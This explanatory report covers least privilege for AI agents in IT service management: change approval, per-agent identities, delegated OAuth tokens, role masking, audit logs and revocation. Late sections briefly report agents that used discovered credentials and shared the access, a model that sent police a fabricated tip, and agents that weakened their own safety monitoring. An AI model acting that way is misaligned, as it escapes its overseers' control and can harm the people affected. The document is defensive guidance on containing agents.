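# Least privilege for AI agents in IT service management: limits on data, tools and timing

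## IT service workflows and the AI agents that act in them

IT service management (ITSM) is the set of processes and software by which an organisation handles IT requests, faults and changes. AI agents now do part of that work. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls software tools in a loop to complete a task. The user states the task in ordinary language, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes. In an IT department, the tools may read tickets, search logs, reset accounts, restart services or alter live systems. An agent that makes a mistake or is misled by an outsider can therefore do much of the harm that a careless administrator could.

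That risk is addressed by least privilege, an old rule of computer security under which an actor should hold only the permissions its current job needs. For an agent in ITSM, this means limiting the data it can read, the tools it can call and when it may act.

### From ticket to closure

Consider a company whose staff reach internal systems from home through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that ends at a machine called the VPN gateway. An employee reports that the gateway keeps dropping her connection. Her report becomes a ticket, the record of one request or fault. Tickets often contain text written by people outside the IT team. A ticket asking for new software would be a service request, but hers is an incident, which UNC's *servicenow dictionary*, a university glossary, defines as an unplanned interruption to a service or a reduction in its quality. The definition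 also covers faults that have not yet affected the service, such as one failed disk in a mirrored set.

The service desk sets the ticket's priority based on impact and urgency, then assigns the ticket to a team. The team searches the gateway's logs, past tickets and known errors for the cause. Known errors are problems with a documented root cause and workaround.

Diagnosis also draws on the configuration management database (CMDB). *Overview of CMDB*, a manual page from ServiceNow, a large vendor of ITSM software, calls the entries "configuration items". These can be physical, such as a router, logical, such as a database instance, or conceptual, such as an ordering service. Each item has attributes (a server may be marked as development, test or production) and, more usefully, relationships to other items. In ServiceNow's example, losing some disk drives takes down a database, which stops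 the service that the HR department uses to order equipment for new employees. The same kind of record would show which offices and applications lose their connection while the gateway restarts. That is the restart's blast radius, the set of systems and people an action could harm if it goes wrong. Errors in the records make the estimate of the blast radius less accurate.

If the repair alters a live system, the team files a change request, the record that proposes, approves and schedules the alteration. ServiceNow's *State model and transitions* describes the states a request passes through. The request is New while its author drafts it. In Assess, peers and technical staff review it. In Authorize, the change managers and a change advisory board (CAB), a group that reviews proposed changes, schedule it and give final permission. The request is then Scheduled until the work starts, when it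 moves to Implement. In Review, the requester decides whether the change succeeded, and the request is then Closed. Under Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary*, an incident is closed when the customer or user is satisfied that the problem is gone, so the ticket stays open if the employee's connection still drops after a successful change.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

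Some changes skip part of this path. ServiceNow's *Change types* distinguishes three kinds, following ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on IT service management. A standard change is a low-risk, repeatable change, such as the routine renewal of a website's security certificate. The organisation has approved this type of change in advance, so each instance bypasses Assess and Authorize. An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, to end a major incident or apply an urgent security patch. It bypasses peer review but still needs the board's sign-off. Every other change is a normal change, which needs two levels of approval and usually takes place inside a maintenance window or outside a blackout window, when nobody should change the system.

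A change's type depends on its circumstances as much as on the technical work. A patch for the VPN gateway is a standard change if it comes from a tested, pre-approved template, an emergency change if attackers are already exploiting the flaw it repairs, and a normal change otherwise. An agent able to install the patch can't determine the type from the patch file alone, so it also needs to know the patch's approval history and the current threat.

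The University of Missouri System's *Change Management Policy*, revised in February 2025, adapts the scheme by splitting its middle category in two. A direct supervisor approves "minor" changes, while "major" ones go to the CAB and must be logged two weeks ahead. CAB members also monitor the recorded approvals for staff who approve their own changes without authority, a precaution that matters more when the proposer is software that can file requests all day. The policy sets aside certain times for standard changes, including Tuesdays from 5 to 7 a.m. Each new kind of standard change goes before the board and a group of directors once, and after that staff may make changes of that kind without asking. This one-time review is the obvious existing procedure to build on for a company that wants an agent to act alone.

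### Accounts, roles, lists and tokens

Approval decides whether a change should happen. A separate set of mechanisms decides whether the computer will let a given actor carry it out.

An account is a system's record of a person or program allowed to use the system, and permissions and log entries are attached to the account. A role is a named bundle of permissions that administrators assign to accounts. In ServiceNow's software, for instance, reading the CMDB's tables directly requires one role, and updating records usually requires a more powerful one. An access control list (ACL) is attached to a resource rather than to an account. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an ACL as a list of the entities authorised to access a resource, together with their access rights.

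IETF's *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* defines an access token as a string that represents a permission already granted. A program presents the token in place of the owner's password. A tool call is a structured request in which the model names a tool, such as "restart service", and supplies its inputs, such as the gateway's name. Ordinary software then carries out or refuses the request, so an organisation can enforce a limit at that step without relying on the model's judgement.

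### Least privilege, 1975 and after

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists least privilege as the sixth of eight design principles for protecting stored information. Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An earlier version of the principle had appeared in *Communications of the ACM* the year before. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that the rule chiefly limits the damage that an accident or error can do. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses of privilege less likely, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse (reprinted in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*).

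None of these reasons depends on the actor being malicious or on anyone foreseeing how it will fail, so the argument applies to a language model with little change. A current US government definition of least privilege, from NIST, already covers processes that act on behalf of users. Another of the eight principles, that access should be refused unless explicitly permitted, supports least privilege. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock out someone who then complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in and may go unnoticed.

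Organizations were already granting more access than least privilege allows before AI agents arrived. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows were over-privileged.

### Why an agent strains the rule

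Least privilege requires knowing what access a job needs. This is feasible for a phone app because, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, the app does a fixed set of things, its developer declares the permissions, and an analyst can read the code to check whether it needs them. An agent instead chooses its steps at run time, and the access it needs depends on a task description that may change. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but its working memory now holds outside text that could distort any new estimate of them. Wiping the memory is secure but discards the agent's work.

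Fault-finding is harder still because the gateway ticket describes only a symptom. The agent might start with the gateway's log, find that connections drop when users' logins expire, and then need the log of a separate login server, which nobody foresaw when the ticket arrived.

An administrator who sets an agent's permissions in advance may grant too much or too little. If the grant is too broad, an attacker can exploit the extra permissions through prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. If the grant is too narrow, a person must approve each extension and may do so without checking it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, though this alone does not prove carelessness, since most of those requests may have been reasonable. *Authorization Architectures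 for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's value lies in its flexibility, which tempts developers to grant many tools and credentials at the start.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software could predict the permissions a task needs from its text, using requests from an invented company with 15 possible permissions. On the 100 requests held back for testing, the commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5, given six worked examples, withheld a needed permission in 11% of cases and granted at least one unneeded permission in 42%. A much smaller model trained for the purpose withheld a needed permission in 21% of cases and granted at least one unneeded permission in 23%. Noyan had decided in advance that a model fit for deployment should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have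 an average precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both criteria.

Compared with granting every permission, a fixed limit per department removed 27.9% of permissions, weighted by risk. Adding the trained model's prediction raised the total to 84.4%, though that includes permissions removed by mistake. Every request in the test came with a settled list of the permissions it required. A fault ticket has no such list until somebody has found the fault, so the error rates would probably be higher for fault tickets.

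*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts least privilege first among its principles for agents. It recommends that the scope of an agent's permissions adjust as the task evolves, with explicit authorisation for every increase.

### ServiceNow's Level 1 agent

Level 1 staff on an IT service desk handle simple, repetitive problems first and pass the rest to higher levels. In February 2026, ServiceNow announced an agent for this work, the Level 1 Service Desk AI Specialist. According to TechTarget's *ServiceNow touts AI governance for its Autonomous Workforce*, a card in the company's demonstration listed the agent's duties as password resets and account unlocks, software installation, network connectivity issues, and VPN access troubleshooting. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a demonstration in which an employee could not log in to a VPN. The agent traced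 the failure to her VPN token (here a one-time password, not an access token), refreshed it and confirmed that the fix worked.

*Exploring AI Workforce*, ServiceNow's manual from March 2026, describes a more limited agent than the card does. It lists two skills, general inquiries and laptop issues, and five tasks: classifying and assigning tickets, triage and diagnosis, investigating and resolving, communicating updates, and escalating or rerouting what the agent cannot solve. ServiceNow says in its current store listing that the agent searches knowledge articles, past incidents and known errors, scores its own proposed answer, and reassigns the ticket to a person if the score falls below a threshold. A manager chooses the operating mode, which either lets the agent post resolutions directly or requires a person to approve each one first.

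The listing also describes a lapse in least privilege. The component that submits catalogue requests, such as those for software access, used to run with every role of the session that invoked it. A privileged user, or a prompt injection, could therefore have submitted requests with those privileges. ServiceNow has since limited the component to two roles.

Permissions must set limits on even the simplest of these tasks. In FedScoop's *AI agents are ready to act. Is government ready to let them?*, the ServiceNow executive Mike Hurt warns against letting an agent that resets passwords also reopen an account that the security team has frozen during an investigation. The two tasks can be very similar in software, but they need approval from different people. Hurt also cites a ServiceNow survey of 285 IT executives, in which more than nine in ten were piloting or implementing agents and 5% had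 redesigned jobs, workflows and controls for them.

The performance figures come from ServiceNow and its customers. In February the company said that its agents handled more than 90% of its own employees' IT requests and that the Level 1 agent resolved cases 99% faster than people did. The speed figure means little without the share of cases that the agent passes to human staff, which Techzine's *ServiceNow replaces people with AI specialists using Autonomous Workforce* called the big question. By May the agent was generally available. Techzine's *ServiceNow expands autonomous workforce to nearly all business roles* repeated the 99% figure and added that the City of Raleigh reports that its virtual agent resolves 98% of its IT tickets. The company also said in May that 91% of cases were resolved without reassignment, but that figure covers HR, finance and legal work, according to ITPro's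 *'Advisory AI has run its course'*. A decision about permissions depends on how often agents take wrong or harmful actions, which none of these figures measures.

In October 2026 ServiceNow launched Flow, a product that widens the range of buyers. It handles password resets, account unlocks and access requests inside Slack and Microsoft Teams. Gillin (2026) reports in *ServiceNow launches conversational interface to its service desk* that the demonstration included a VPN workflow that asks for a manager's authorisation when needed. An IT manager can also turn a solved case into an automated workflow with one click, which adds to what the software does unattended.

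### The gateway ticket in an agent's hands

Suppose the company gives the gateway ticket to an agent with its own account. The agent can read the ticket and the gateway's logs. It may restart the VPN service, because the company has approved that restart as a standard change during certain hours. It may also draft a normal change request for a patch, which people must approve and carry out.

The restart is the only action here that the agent itself performs on a live system, although the patch sounds more serious. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, separates the power to propose a change from the power to execute it. It finds comparatively strong evidence for reading and diagnosis, and much less complete evidence as agents get closer to changing systems.

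Limits on data, tools and timing all apply to this agent, and each can fail while the other two hold. If the restart tool works only on the gateway and only at night, but the agent can open the logs of every server in the company, it may copy a colleague's private details into a ticket that the wrong people can read. If the agent can read only the gateway's logs and restart machines only at night, but the restart tool accepts any machine's name, one wrong name in a tool call can take down the payroll database. If the agent reads only what it should and restarts the right service, but does so at ten on a Monday morning, it disconnects everyone who is working from home.

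## Why each agent gets its own identity, and whose authority it uses

The gateway agent in the example has its own account, but many agents now in use do not. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes how people sharing their own login details with agents has quickly become common. The alternative is an agent identity, an account that belongs to one agent and holds its permissions, its owner's name and its log entries. The argument for agent identities starts from an organisation's need to find out who performed an action, judge whether a permission is still justified, and withdraw access without breaking something else.

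### Shared accounts and borrowed accounts

Suppose the company lets the gateway agent log in as "netops" instead of creating a new account for it. Netops is a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person, and a nightly backup script and a monitoring program already use it. One night the VPN service restarts and drops everyone's connection. The log records the account as netops, which could mean any of the three programs. At the next access review, the reviewer sees that netops may restart services, can't tell which program needs that permission, and leaves it in place. If she later disables the account because the agent is misbehaving, the backups stop as well.

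A borrowed human account fails the same tests for other reasons. If the agent logs in as the network engineer who set it up, the log records its actions under her name alone. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that such a log may show that an employee's account reached a system, but not whether the employee started the action, the agent acted for her, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. The company then loses what NIST calls non-repudiation. It can't hold the engineer to an entry under her name, because she can truthfully answer that the software may have done it. Reviewers find nothing wrong with the account, because her job justifies every permission on it, even those the agent doesn't need. Disabling the account to stop the agent also locks out the engineer during the incident.

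Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that an agent should never borrow a person's login. He adds that an agent with a borrowed login can reach everything that person can.

An account that only one agent uses passes all three tests. The case for such accounts rests on administrative experience, not on experiments comparing organisations with and without them, though the logic is simple enough that it hardly needs testing. Such accounts also achieve less than their advocates sometimes imply. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* separates authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorisation, which decides whether that sender may do what it asks. A correctly identified agent may still have far too much access, and an attacker who takes control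 of it can use all of that access under the agent's name.

### An entry in a directory, with a person behind it

In computer security, a principal is any entity whose authority a system can represent, limit and audit. An agent identity is an administrative means of doing this. It does not make the agent a legal or moral person, though writers on this subject often call agents "first-class principals" or "identity-bearing actors".

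Bradshaw (2026) argues in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* that a person must be accountable for an agent because the agent itself cannot accept a policy briefing, complete ethics training or face discipline. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies issued guidance asking for a distinct identity for every agent, the commentator Surace likewise wrote in Enterprise Security Tech that "every agent should have a human owner."

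The person named as an agent's owner needs the power to stop it. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) note in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk AI system to have real authority to halt it. On their reading, an agent that no human can stop breaches the article even if nobody attacks it. Many IT service agents will fall outside the high-risk category, but the requirement is still a good test of who owns them. If the gateway agent's owner has to ask another team to switch it off, that team is closer to being the owner.

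The agent's owner is responsible for its existence, purpose and permissions, while the person who asks the agent to do something is responsible for that request.

### One restart under three arrangements

Thakker would decide whose authority an agent uses by first asking whether it is doing the company's work or one person's. A ticket-triage agent handles everyone's tickets, so he would have it act under its own identity, able to read the whole queue but to change only a ticket's routing and labels. An agent that changes infrastructure usually works for a particular engineer, so its requests should carry the engineer's identity as well as its own. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* makes nearly the same distinction, between agents that a user starts and agents that a schedule, an alarm or another agent triggers. The gateway agent that restarts the VPN service can be started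 either way.

In the first case, a ticket arrives at night, during the hours for which the company has approved the restart as a standard change. The agent picks the ticket from the queue and works under its own account. The gateway checks the agent's role, finds the restart permission and carries out the call. The log lists the agent and correctly leaves the "on behalf of" field empty, because the employee who reported the fault has no right to restart a gateway and could not lend that right to the agent. But her ticket still triggered the restart. A program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy, and an agent with its own account runs this risk whenever outsiders can write to its queue. The company protects itself by setting the machine, the action and the hours in advance, so that nothing in a ticket can add to them.

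With delegated authority, the agent uses a person's permissions. When an engineer with an approved change asks the agent to restart the gateway, the request to the gateway includes both their names. Under Thakker's rule, the agent can then do only what both are allowed to do. If the engineer may restart the gateway and the payroll database, but the agent may restart only the gateway, the agent can't restart the payroll database for the engineer. A junior colleague who may restart neither can't use the agent to restart them.

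In the mixed arrangement, the agent diagnoses the fault on its own authority at ten in the morning. It can't restart anything outside the approved hours, so it passes its findings to the engineer. She obtains approval for an emergency change and lends the agent her authority for a single restart.

| What the log records | Own account | Delegated authority | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Gateway agent | Gateway agent | Gateway agent |
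| On behalf of | Nobody | The engineer | Nobody for the diagnosis, the engineer for the restart |
| Permission used | The agent's restart role | The engineer's restart permission, within the agent's own limits | The agent's reading role, then the engineer's restart permission |
| Grounds | Ticket and standard change | The engineer's request and her approved change | Ticket, then the engineer's request and the emergency change |
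| Who answers for it | The agent's owner and those who approved the standard change | The engineer for the request, the owner for the agent | The owner for the diagnosis, both for the restart |

The mixed arrangement suits fault-finding best and is the easiest to get wrong. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft says an agent can use its own identity, a user's delegated permission or "some mix of both", and that teams consistently fail to make a clear choice between them. It warns that the ambiguity becomes apparent during an incident, when nobody can establish who authorised an action or under what role.

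A more immediate danger is that the software tries the engineer's permission, is refused, and quietly falls back on the agent's own. People can then obtain through the agent what the company has denied them. The company therefore has to decide beforehand whose authority each tool uses, and the agent must not be able to change that choice. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* observes that an agent may also act for several people within one task. If twelve employees report the same VPN fault and none of them has the right to restart a gateway, acting for all twelve doesn't give the agent that right.

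### A token with two names on it

For delegation to work, the gateway needs proof of both identities. The usual mechanism is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), published in 2020 by the IETF, which sets many internet standards.

1. The engineer signs in and receives a token that represents her. The agent has a credential of its own.
2. The agent sends both to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. Her token is the "subject token", for the party on whose behalf the request is made, and the agent's is the "actor token".
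3. The server checks whether this agent may act for this engineer and, if so, issues a new, signed token. Its `sub` field names the engineer and its `act` field names the agent. Other fields can limit it to one recipient (the gateway), one kind of action (the restart) and a few minutes.
4. The gateway verifies the signature, applies its rules to both names and writes both into its log.

The same standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the engineer, so the gateway can't detect that an agent is involved. A product can therefore "support token exchange" without identifying the agent, and a buyer should ask the vendor to show the `act` field in a real log entry.

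AWS warns against letting the agent assume the user's role, a shortcut with the same defect. The audit trail then doesn't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, and the agent has all of the user's permissions for the whole session. Some products limit those permissions by restricting the inherited roles to an approved list, which is called role masking, but this doesn't fix the audit trail.

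Longer delegation chains are harder to handle. If the gateway agent hands part of its work to another agent, RFC 8693 lets the new token record the earlier actors by nesting one `act` field inside another. Of these actors, the gateway considers only the current one when it decides on access, and the earlier ones are informational. Nesting alone does not guarantee that permissions shrink at each step.

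Standards bodies are now working on this gap, among others, and NIST's post lists several specifications in progress. Transaction Tokens, an IETF draft, would carry the context of an authorisation along the chain of calls and help ensure that the authorisation narrows with each delegation. WIMSE, also at the IETF, concerns identities for software that runs across many systems. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, a third IETF draft, lets a company's existing sign-on system confirm a user's identity to another application, so the company keeps central control over what an agent can reach on the user's behalf. AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, gives applications a common way to check with an external policy service whether to permit an action.

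The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that people and agents expect fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing, and that its threat modelling focused on this mismatch. In its October 2025 white paper, the foundation had called for agents to stop acting as if they were the user.

NIST is partway through a project on agent identity, which began in February with the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper drew more than 600 responses. In October, Booth (2026) and colleagues at NIST and the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and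 traceable to whoever launched it. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It still plans to publish a practice guide with worked examples.

The pieces for a two-name token already exist inside one company, but mostly not between companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* describes how Amazon blocked a shopping agent that did not identify itself, and reports no adopted protocol that lets one organisation's agent prove to another who it is and whom it acts for. An IT department whose VPN gateway belongs to an outside supplier has the same problem.

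### A lasting identity or permission for one task

Guidance from 2026 seems to conflict on how long an agent's identity and permissions should last. Microsoft advises organisations to keep the identity stable and put time limits on its entitlements, namely role activations, tokens and approvals. It says most real deployments already keep the identity stable, so that the agent can be managed over its life, and add narrow privileges only for the duration of a workflow. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) tell developers to scope permissions "to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity".

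Much of the conflict is only apparent. The Consensus objects to attaching permissions to a lasting identity, not to the identity itself. Its next principle calls for unique, verifiable identifiers and for credentials that expire and that the agent cannot pass on. Microsoft also wants extra access to end when the workflow does.

Microsoft and the Consensus differ mainly on what permissions an agent holds between jobs. Microsoft accepts a minimal baseline role, to which the agent returns after each job. Read strictly, the Consensus would leave the gateway agent with no permissions between tickets, and it would have even the right to read the gateway's log only for the duration of a ticket. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) sets the same target, which it calls "zero standing privilege".

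If someone steals the agent's credential while no ticket is open, they can read whatever the baseline covers under Microsoft's arrangement, but nothing under the stricter one until a ticket triggers a grant. The stricter arrangement is safer, but by less than it appears if anyone who works at the company, or anyone who can email the company, can open a ticket.

A drawback of the stricter arrangement is that each task's needs must be worked out before the task begins, and neither model in Noyan's experiment did that accurately enough. Microsoft's baseline avoids that prediction for routine reading by deciding on access once.

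The two positions are compatible if the baseline covers only what the agent needs to pick up a ticket, and the ticket type then adds a small set of permissions that people have approved in advance. A broad "Reader" role, chosen because it was quick, is too large a baseline for this. According to Microsoft's guidance, problems usually start with that choice. The agent begins with read access, the team then wants it to fix what it finds, and somebody adds write access without redesigning the role.

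Bengio and colleagues cite research on software that creates, copies and destroys task-specific agents too quickly for lasting credentials to work, but Microsoft advises against creating a new identity for every task. A company can address both concerns by registering each kind of agent once, with an owner, and giving each running copy a temporary credential linked to that registration. China's national standards committee is developing similar identifiers, with separate codes for an agent's software package and for each instance of it.

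NIST had asked in its concept paper whether an agent's identity should persist or be tied to specific tasks, as Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports. The October tenets combine an accountable identity with minimal, temporary and revocable access, which is compatible with either kind of identity.

### Registration, ownership and review

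Managing an agent starts with registering it. The entry should contain a unique name, the owner, the roles and tools the agent may use, and a statement of purpose, which in Microsoft's wording covers "what it is allowed to do and why". Bradshaw would add the declared operating mode, so that a reviewer can see whether the agent may act alone. The gateway agent's purpose might be to diagnose VPN faults and restart the VPN service during the approved hours, which is narrow enough for somebody to notice when the agent starts doing something else.

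The entry also needs a rule for when the owner changes jobs. HR systems normally notify the IT department when an employee leaves, but they send no notice about the agents that employee owned. By default, an agent without an owner should stop until it has a new one.

Access review is the periodic check that each permission is still justified. AWS criticises organisations that review agents on the same schedule as staff, often once a year, because an agent's permissions can drift much faster as teams add tools and rewrite prompts. One cause of drift is that when an agent gets an "access denied" error, an administrator grants the missing permission to get it working, and nobody asks whether the agent should have that access. Each grant looks minor, so reviewers don't see the trend in any single review.

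The number of accounts makes permissions harder to review. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, machine identities, which include service accounts, tokens and automated workflows as well as agents, outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. At that scale, people can't do the first pass by hand, so software has to flag the permissions that no agent has used. A reviewer who checks the flagged roles one at a time will still miss those that are dangerous only in combination.

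Guda and colleagues report a consumer finance case that is relevant to what happens when excess permission stays in place but no agent ever uses it. They deployed a group of agents to run "know your customer" checks, the identity and background checks a lender makes before opening an account. The agents fetched credit-bureau data, verified documents, looked up policies and checked bank payments. About four in five cases finished on the same day, while the earlier process typically took two to three days.

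The lender's identity system had no procedure for giving an agent only the access its task required, so the agents ran on production service accounts with permissions far beyond any single task. Access reviews then found grants that no role justified. The unused permissions were a control failure because they would have let the agents do more than a case required, even though no agent had abused a tool and no attacker was involved.

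Guda and colleagues conclude that a regulated firm has to prove to its auditors that the agent could not have gone beyond its task, and that a clean log of what it did isn't enough. Their evidence comes from a single deployment, which they built themselves, and they do not count the excess grants. A service desk that resets passwords is also not subject to the credit laws that raised the stakes for this lender. But access reviews are common well beyond finance, and an agent using a shared administrator account would be hard to defend in any of them.

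### Change of purpose, suspension and deletion

Kantara, an identity-industry group, uses the term "identity drift" for an agent whose abilities change while its authorisation stays the same, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. If the company decides that the gateway agent should also install patches, the agent has a new purpose, and its owner should seek approval as if for a new agent. Microsoft asks for re-approval whenever a workflow changes materially. Bengio and colleagues extend the idea to the agent's underlying model. If a vendor replaces or retrains the model, the organisation should verify the agent again, because the agent has changed even though its account's name and permissions have not.

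Suspending an agent in an emergency takes more than disabling its account, because many systems check a token's signature and expiry time without checking with the issuer whether the account is still active. Suppose the gateway agent receives a one-hour token at 21:45 and its owner disables the account at 21:50. The agent can't obtain a new token, but the old one and any stolen copies still give access to the gateway until 22:45. Jacob Connell of the security firm Quorum Cyber says in Computer Weekly's *Navigating the AI access control minefield* that under the traditional model such reuse could go on for hours or days.

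Revocation must therefore also cover live tokens. One way is to make them expire within minutes, in line with just-in-time access, which leaves little time to misuse them. Connell also recommends checking, each time a token is presented, whether the identity is still active, has been flagged as high-risk or has changed location unexpectedly. This requires a lookup on every call, but it lets a suspension take effect almost at once.

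Thakker warns that an agent with short-lived access tokens still has a long-lived secret if it also holds a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens without a fresh login. He advises tying each token to the machine that requested it, so that a stolen copy is useless elsewhere. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes the official guidance on token lifetimes, revocation and the reuse of stolen tokens. The guidance cites an attack in which foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

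When the engineer loses her right to restart the gateway, delegated tokens that let the agent act with her authority should stop working too. Microsoft recommends practising all of this before an emergency, including disabling the agent's identity, replacing its credentials and undoing its changes.

When an agent is deleted, all its credentials should be deleted too. Kantara lists orphaned identities, which outlive the agent they served, and dormant credentials among the main risks. NIST warns that an agent pursuing its goal may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain privileges. Agents have used credentials they found. In the attack on the AI company Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, OpenAI's agents discovered working credentials and shared the access information with one another. The deleted agent's name should stay on record and never be given to a new agent,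 because old log entries would then point to the wrong agent.

### The log, and who may write to it

A tool's name and a time are not enough to reconstruct the restart. Microsoft's list of fields, with additions from Guda and colleagues and from the Singapore Consensus, comes to this:

- the agent's identity and, where several copies run, the instance
- the user on whose behalf it acted, if any
- the role it used and the permissions actually in force at that moment
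- the system it reached, the action, the inputs to the tool and the result
- the time
- the ticket or case number
- a correlation ID, which is one reference number that links the agent's decision, the tool call and the entry in the gateway's own log

For ITSM, the record should also include the change request and its approver's name. The approver needs a separate field from "on behalf of" because approving a restart that the agent already has permission to perform doesn't give the agent any of the engineer's authority.

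The ticket number links tool calls to the decisions they produce. Without it, the lender in the financial case had tool-call logs that nobody could match to decisions. Guda and colleagues solved this by making the case number compulsory on every tool call, which meant changing each tool's interface. Adding the field at the start takes less work. Microsoft warns of a different gap, where an organisation stores the model's written answers but not the underlying tool calls and authorisation decisions. Such a record looks like an audit trail but is useless in an investigation.

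Logs must also be kept long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. A co-founder of the security firm Mitiga notes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that a fabricated tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would no longer have had the logs from the incident. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months.

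These fields are worth little if the agent can alter them. The Mitiga co-founder advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and relying on the log that the receiving system writes, which here is the gateway's. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), which carries an ABC report, describes OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring during routine work.

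An agent told to clear disk space may delete an old log file without any malicious intent. The gateway agent should therefore have no permission to change or delete log entries, and another team should control the store that holds them. Numbering the entries in sequence helps, because a deletion leaves a gap. It doesn't help with an action that was never logged, a limit that Guda and colleagues acknowledge in their own design, so every tool call has to pass through a point that records it before execution.

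The same reasoning applies to permissions. An agent that can edit its own roles effectively has every permission it could grant itself, whatever list the reviewer approved. Segregation of duties, the rule that no single actor may both propose and approve the same sensitive action, applies here unchanged. The gateway agent may request access to the login server's log and give its reasons, but a person decides, and a system that the agent cannot change grants any approved access.

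## Limits on what the agent can read

Even after a person approves the gateway agent's request to read the login server's log, four layers of control limit what the model receives from it. Invocation rights determine who may start the agent. The agent's run-time identity determines whose permissions it uses. Record rules determine which tables, rows and fields that identity can read. Redaction can then remove sensitive details from a tool's output before it reaches the model.

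ServiceNow's software has separate settings for invocation and identity. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, an agent's access control list limits only who can start the agent, though customers often assume that it limits what the agent does. If the company lets only network engineers start the gateway agent, the list has no effect on which records the agent opens for an engineer. By default, an administrator names the roles that may start an agent, and a user needs only one of them. The administrator can instead allow any logged-in user, or the public, to start it.

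A "run as" setting lets the agent run under one of two identities. As a dynamic user, it runs as whoever invoked it, with that person's delegated authority. As an AI user, it runs under a dedicated account with fixed roles and has its own authority.

### Role masking

Unless something limits it, an agent running as a dynamic user inherits every role in the user's session, as ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* explains. For role masking, administrators can attach an approved list to the workflow (a defined process that calls one or more agents), to the agent and to certain tools. The agent's tools then run with the roles

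R = U ∩ W ∩ A ∩ T

where U is the set of roles the invoking user holds, W, A and T are the approved lists for the workflow, the agent and the tool, and ∩ keeps only the roles that appear on both sides. A layer without a list drops out of the formula. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* restricts T to "skills", which are packaged AI functions such as summarising a log. Other tools use whatever roles remain at the agent.

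Suppose a network administrator opens the VPN ticket and starts a diagnosis workflow. With invented role names, the calculation runs like this:

| Layer | Approved list | Roles left |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's session | None | System admin, HR reader, ticket reader, ticket editor, log reader |
| Workflow | Ticket reader, ticket editor, log reader, patch planner | Ticket reader, ticket editor, log reader |
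| Diagnostic agent | Ticket reader, log reader | Ticket reader, log reader |
| Log-summary skill | Log reader | Log reader |

Masking removes the administrator's system admin and HR roles from the workflow, so even a misled agent can't use them to open personnel files. The workflow's list includes "patch planner", but the agent doesn't get that role because the administrator doesn't hold it and masking never adds roles. If the employee who reported the fault could start the same workflow, the agent probably couldn't read the log, because she is unlikely to hold any of the listed roles.

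Masking works on whole roles, so if "log reader" opens every server log in the company, the skill in the last row can still read all of them. Narrowing that access requires record rules. In ServiceNow's software, these are also access control lists, but they are attached to data instead of agents. ServiceNow's *Permissions-based access control* confirms that agents are subject to the same lists as ordinary users. The company could write a row rule that limits the role to log entries from the gateway and login server, and a field rule that hides callers' phone numbers.

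Tools that run custom scripts can accidentally bypass those rules. The GlideRecord function does not apply them automatically, so a script that uses it may give the model records that the account could not open on screen. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, recommends that such scripts fetch records with the newer GlideRecordSecure function instead.

### AI users and automatic triggers

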